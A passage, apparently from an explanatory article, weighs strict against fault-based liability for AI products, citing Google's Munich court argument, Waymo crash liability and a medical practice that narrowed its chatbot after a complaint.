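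Companies can face liability and stay in business, however. Carmakers and drug companies sell products that sometimes injure people, and they build the cost of claims into their prices. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but the judges found that it had offered no evidence. The risk of withdrawal is probably greatest for free services and for small companies that cannot absorb or insure against a large claim.

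Strict liability can also discourage a safer product if its rivals face a more lenient rule. In much of the US, human drivers pay only for crashes that are their fault. If Waymo had to pay for every crash involving its cars, it could owe compensation even when another driver was at fault, although its cars injure far fewer people. Germany largely avoids this imbalance because it holds the keeper of any car liable for most injuries, whether a person or software was driving.

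The case for strict liability is strongest when the person harmed never chose to use the system. Users can weigh the residual risk against what they gain, but strangers bear it for a product that may do nothing for them. A fault-based rule is much easier to defend for a user who had a specific warning and a realistic way to check, such as a lawyer with a transcript, than for Walters or a child at a school bus, provided they suffer an actual loss.

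Liability can also lead a company to narrow a product without withdrawing it. The doctors' practice turned its chatbot off after the complaint, blocked the subject it had got wrong and turned it back on. A general chatbot can be wrong about any person, company or illness, so its maker cannot rely on a filter for one word. It would have to set a stricter threshold for the most dangerous subjects, which would also block some correct answers.
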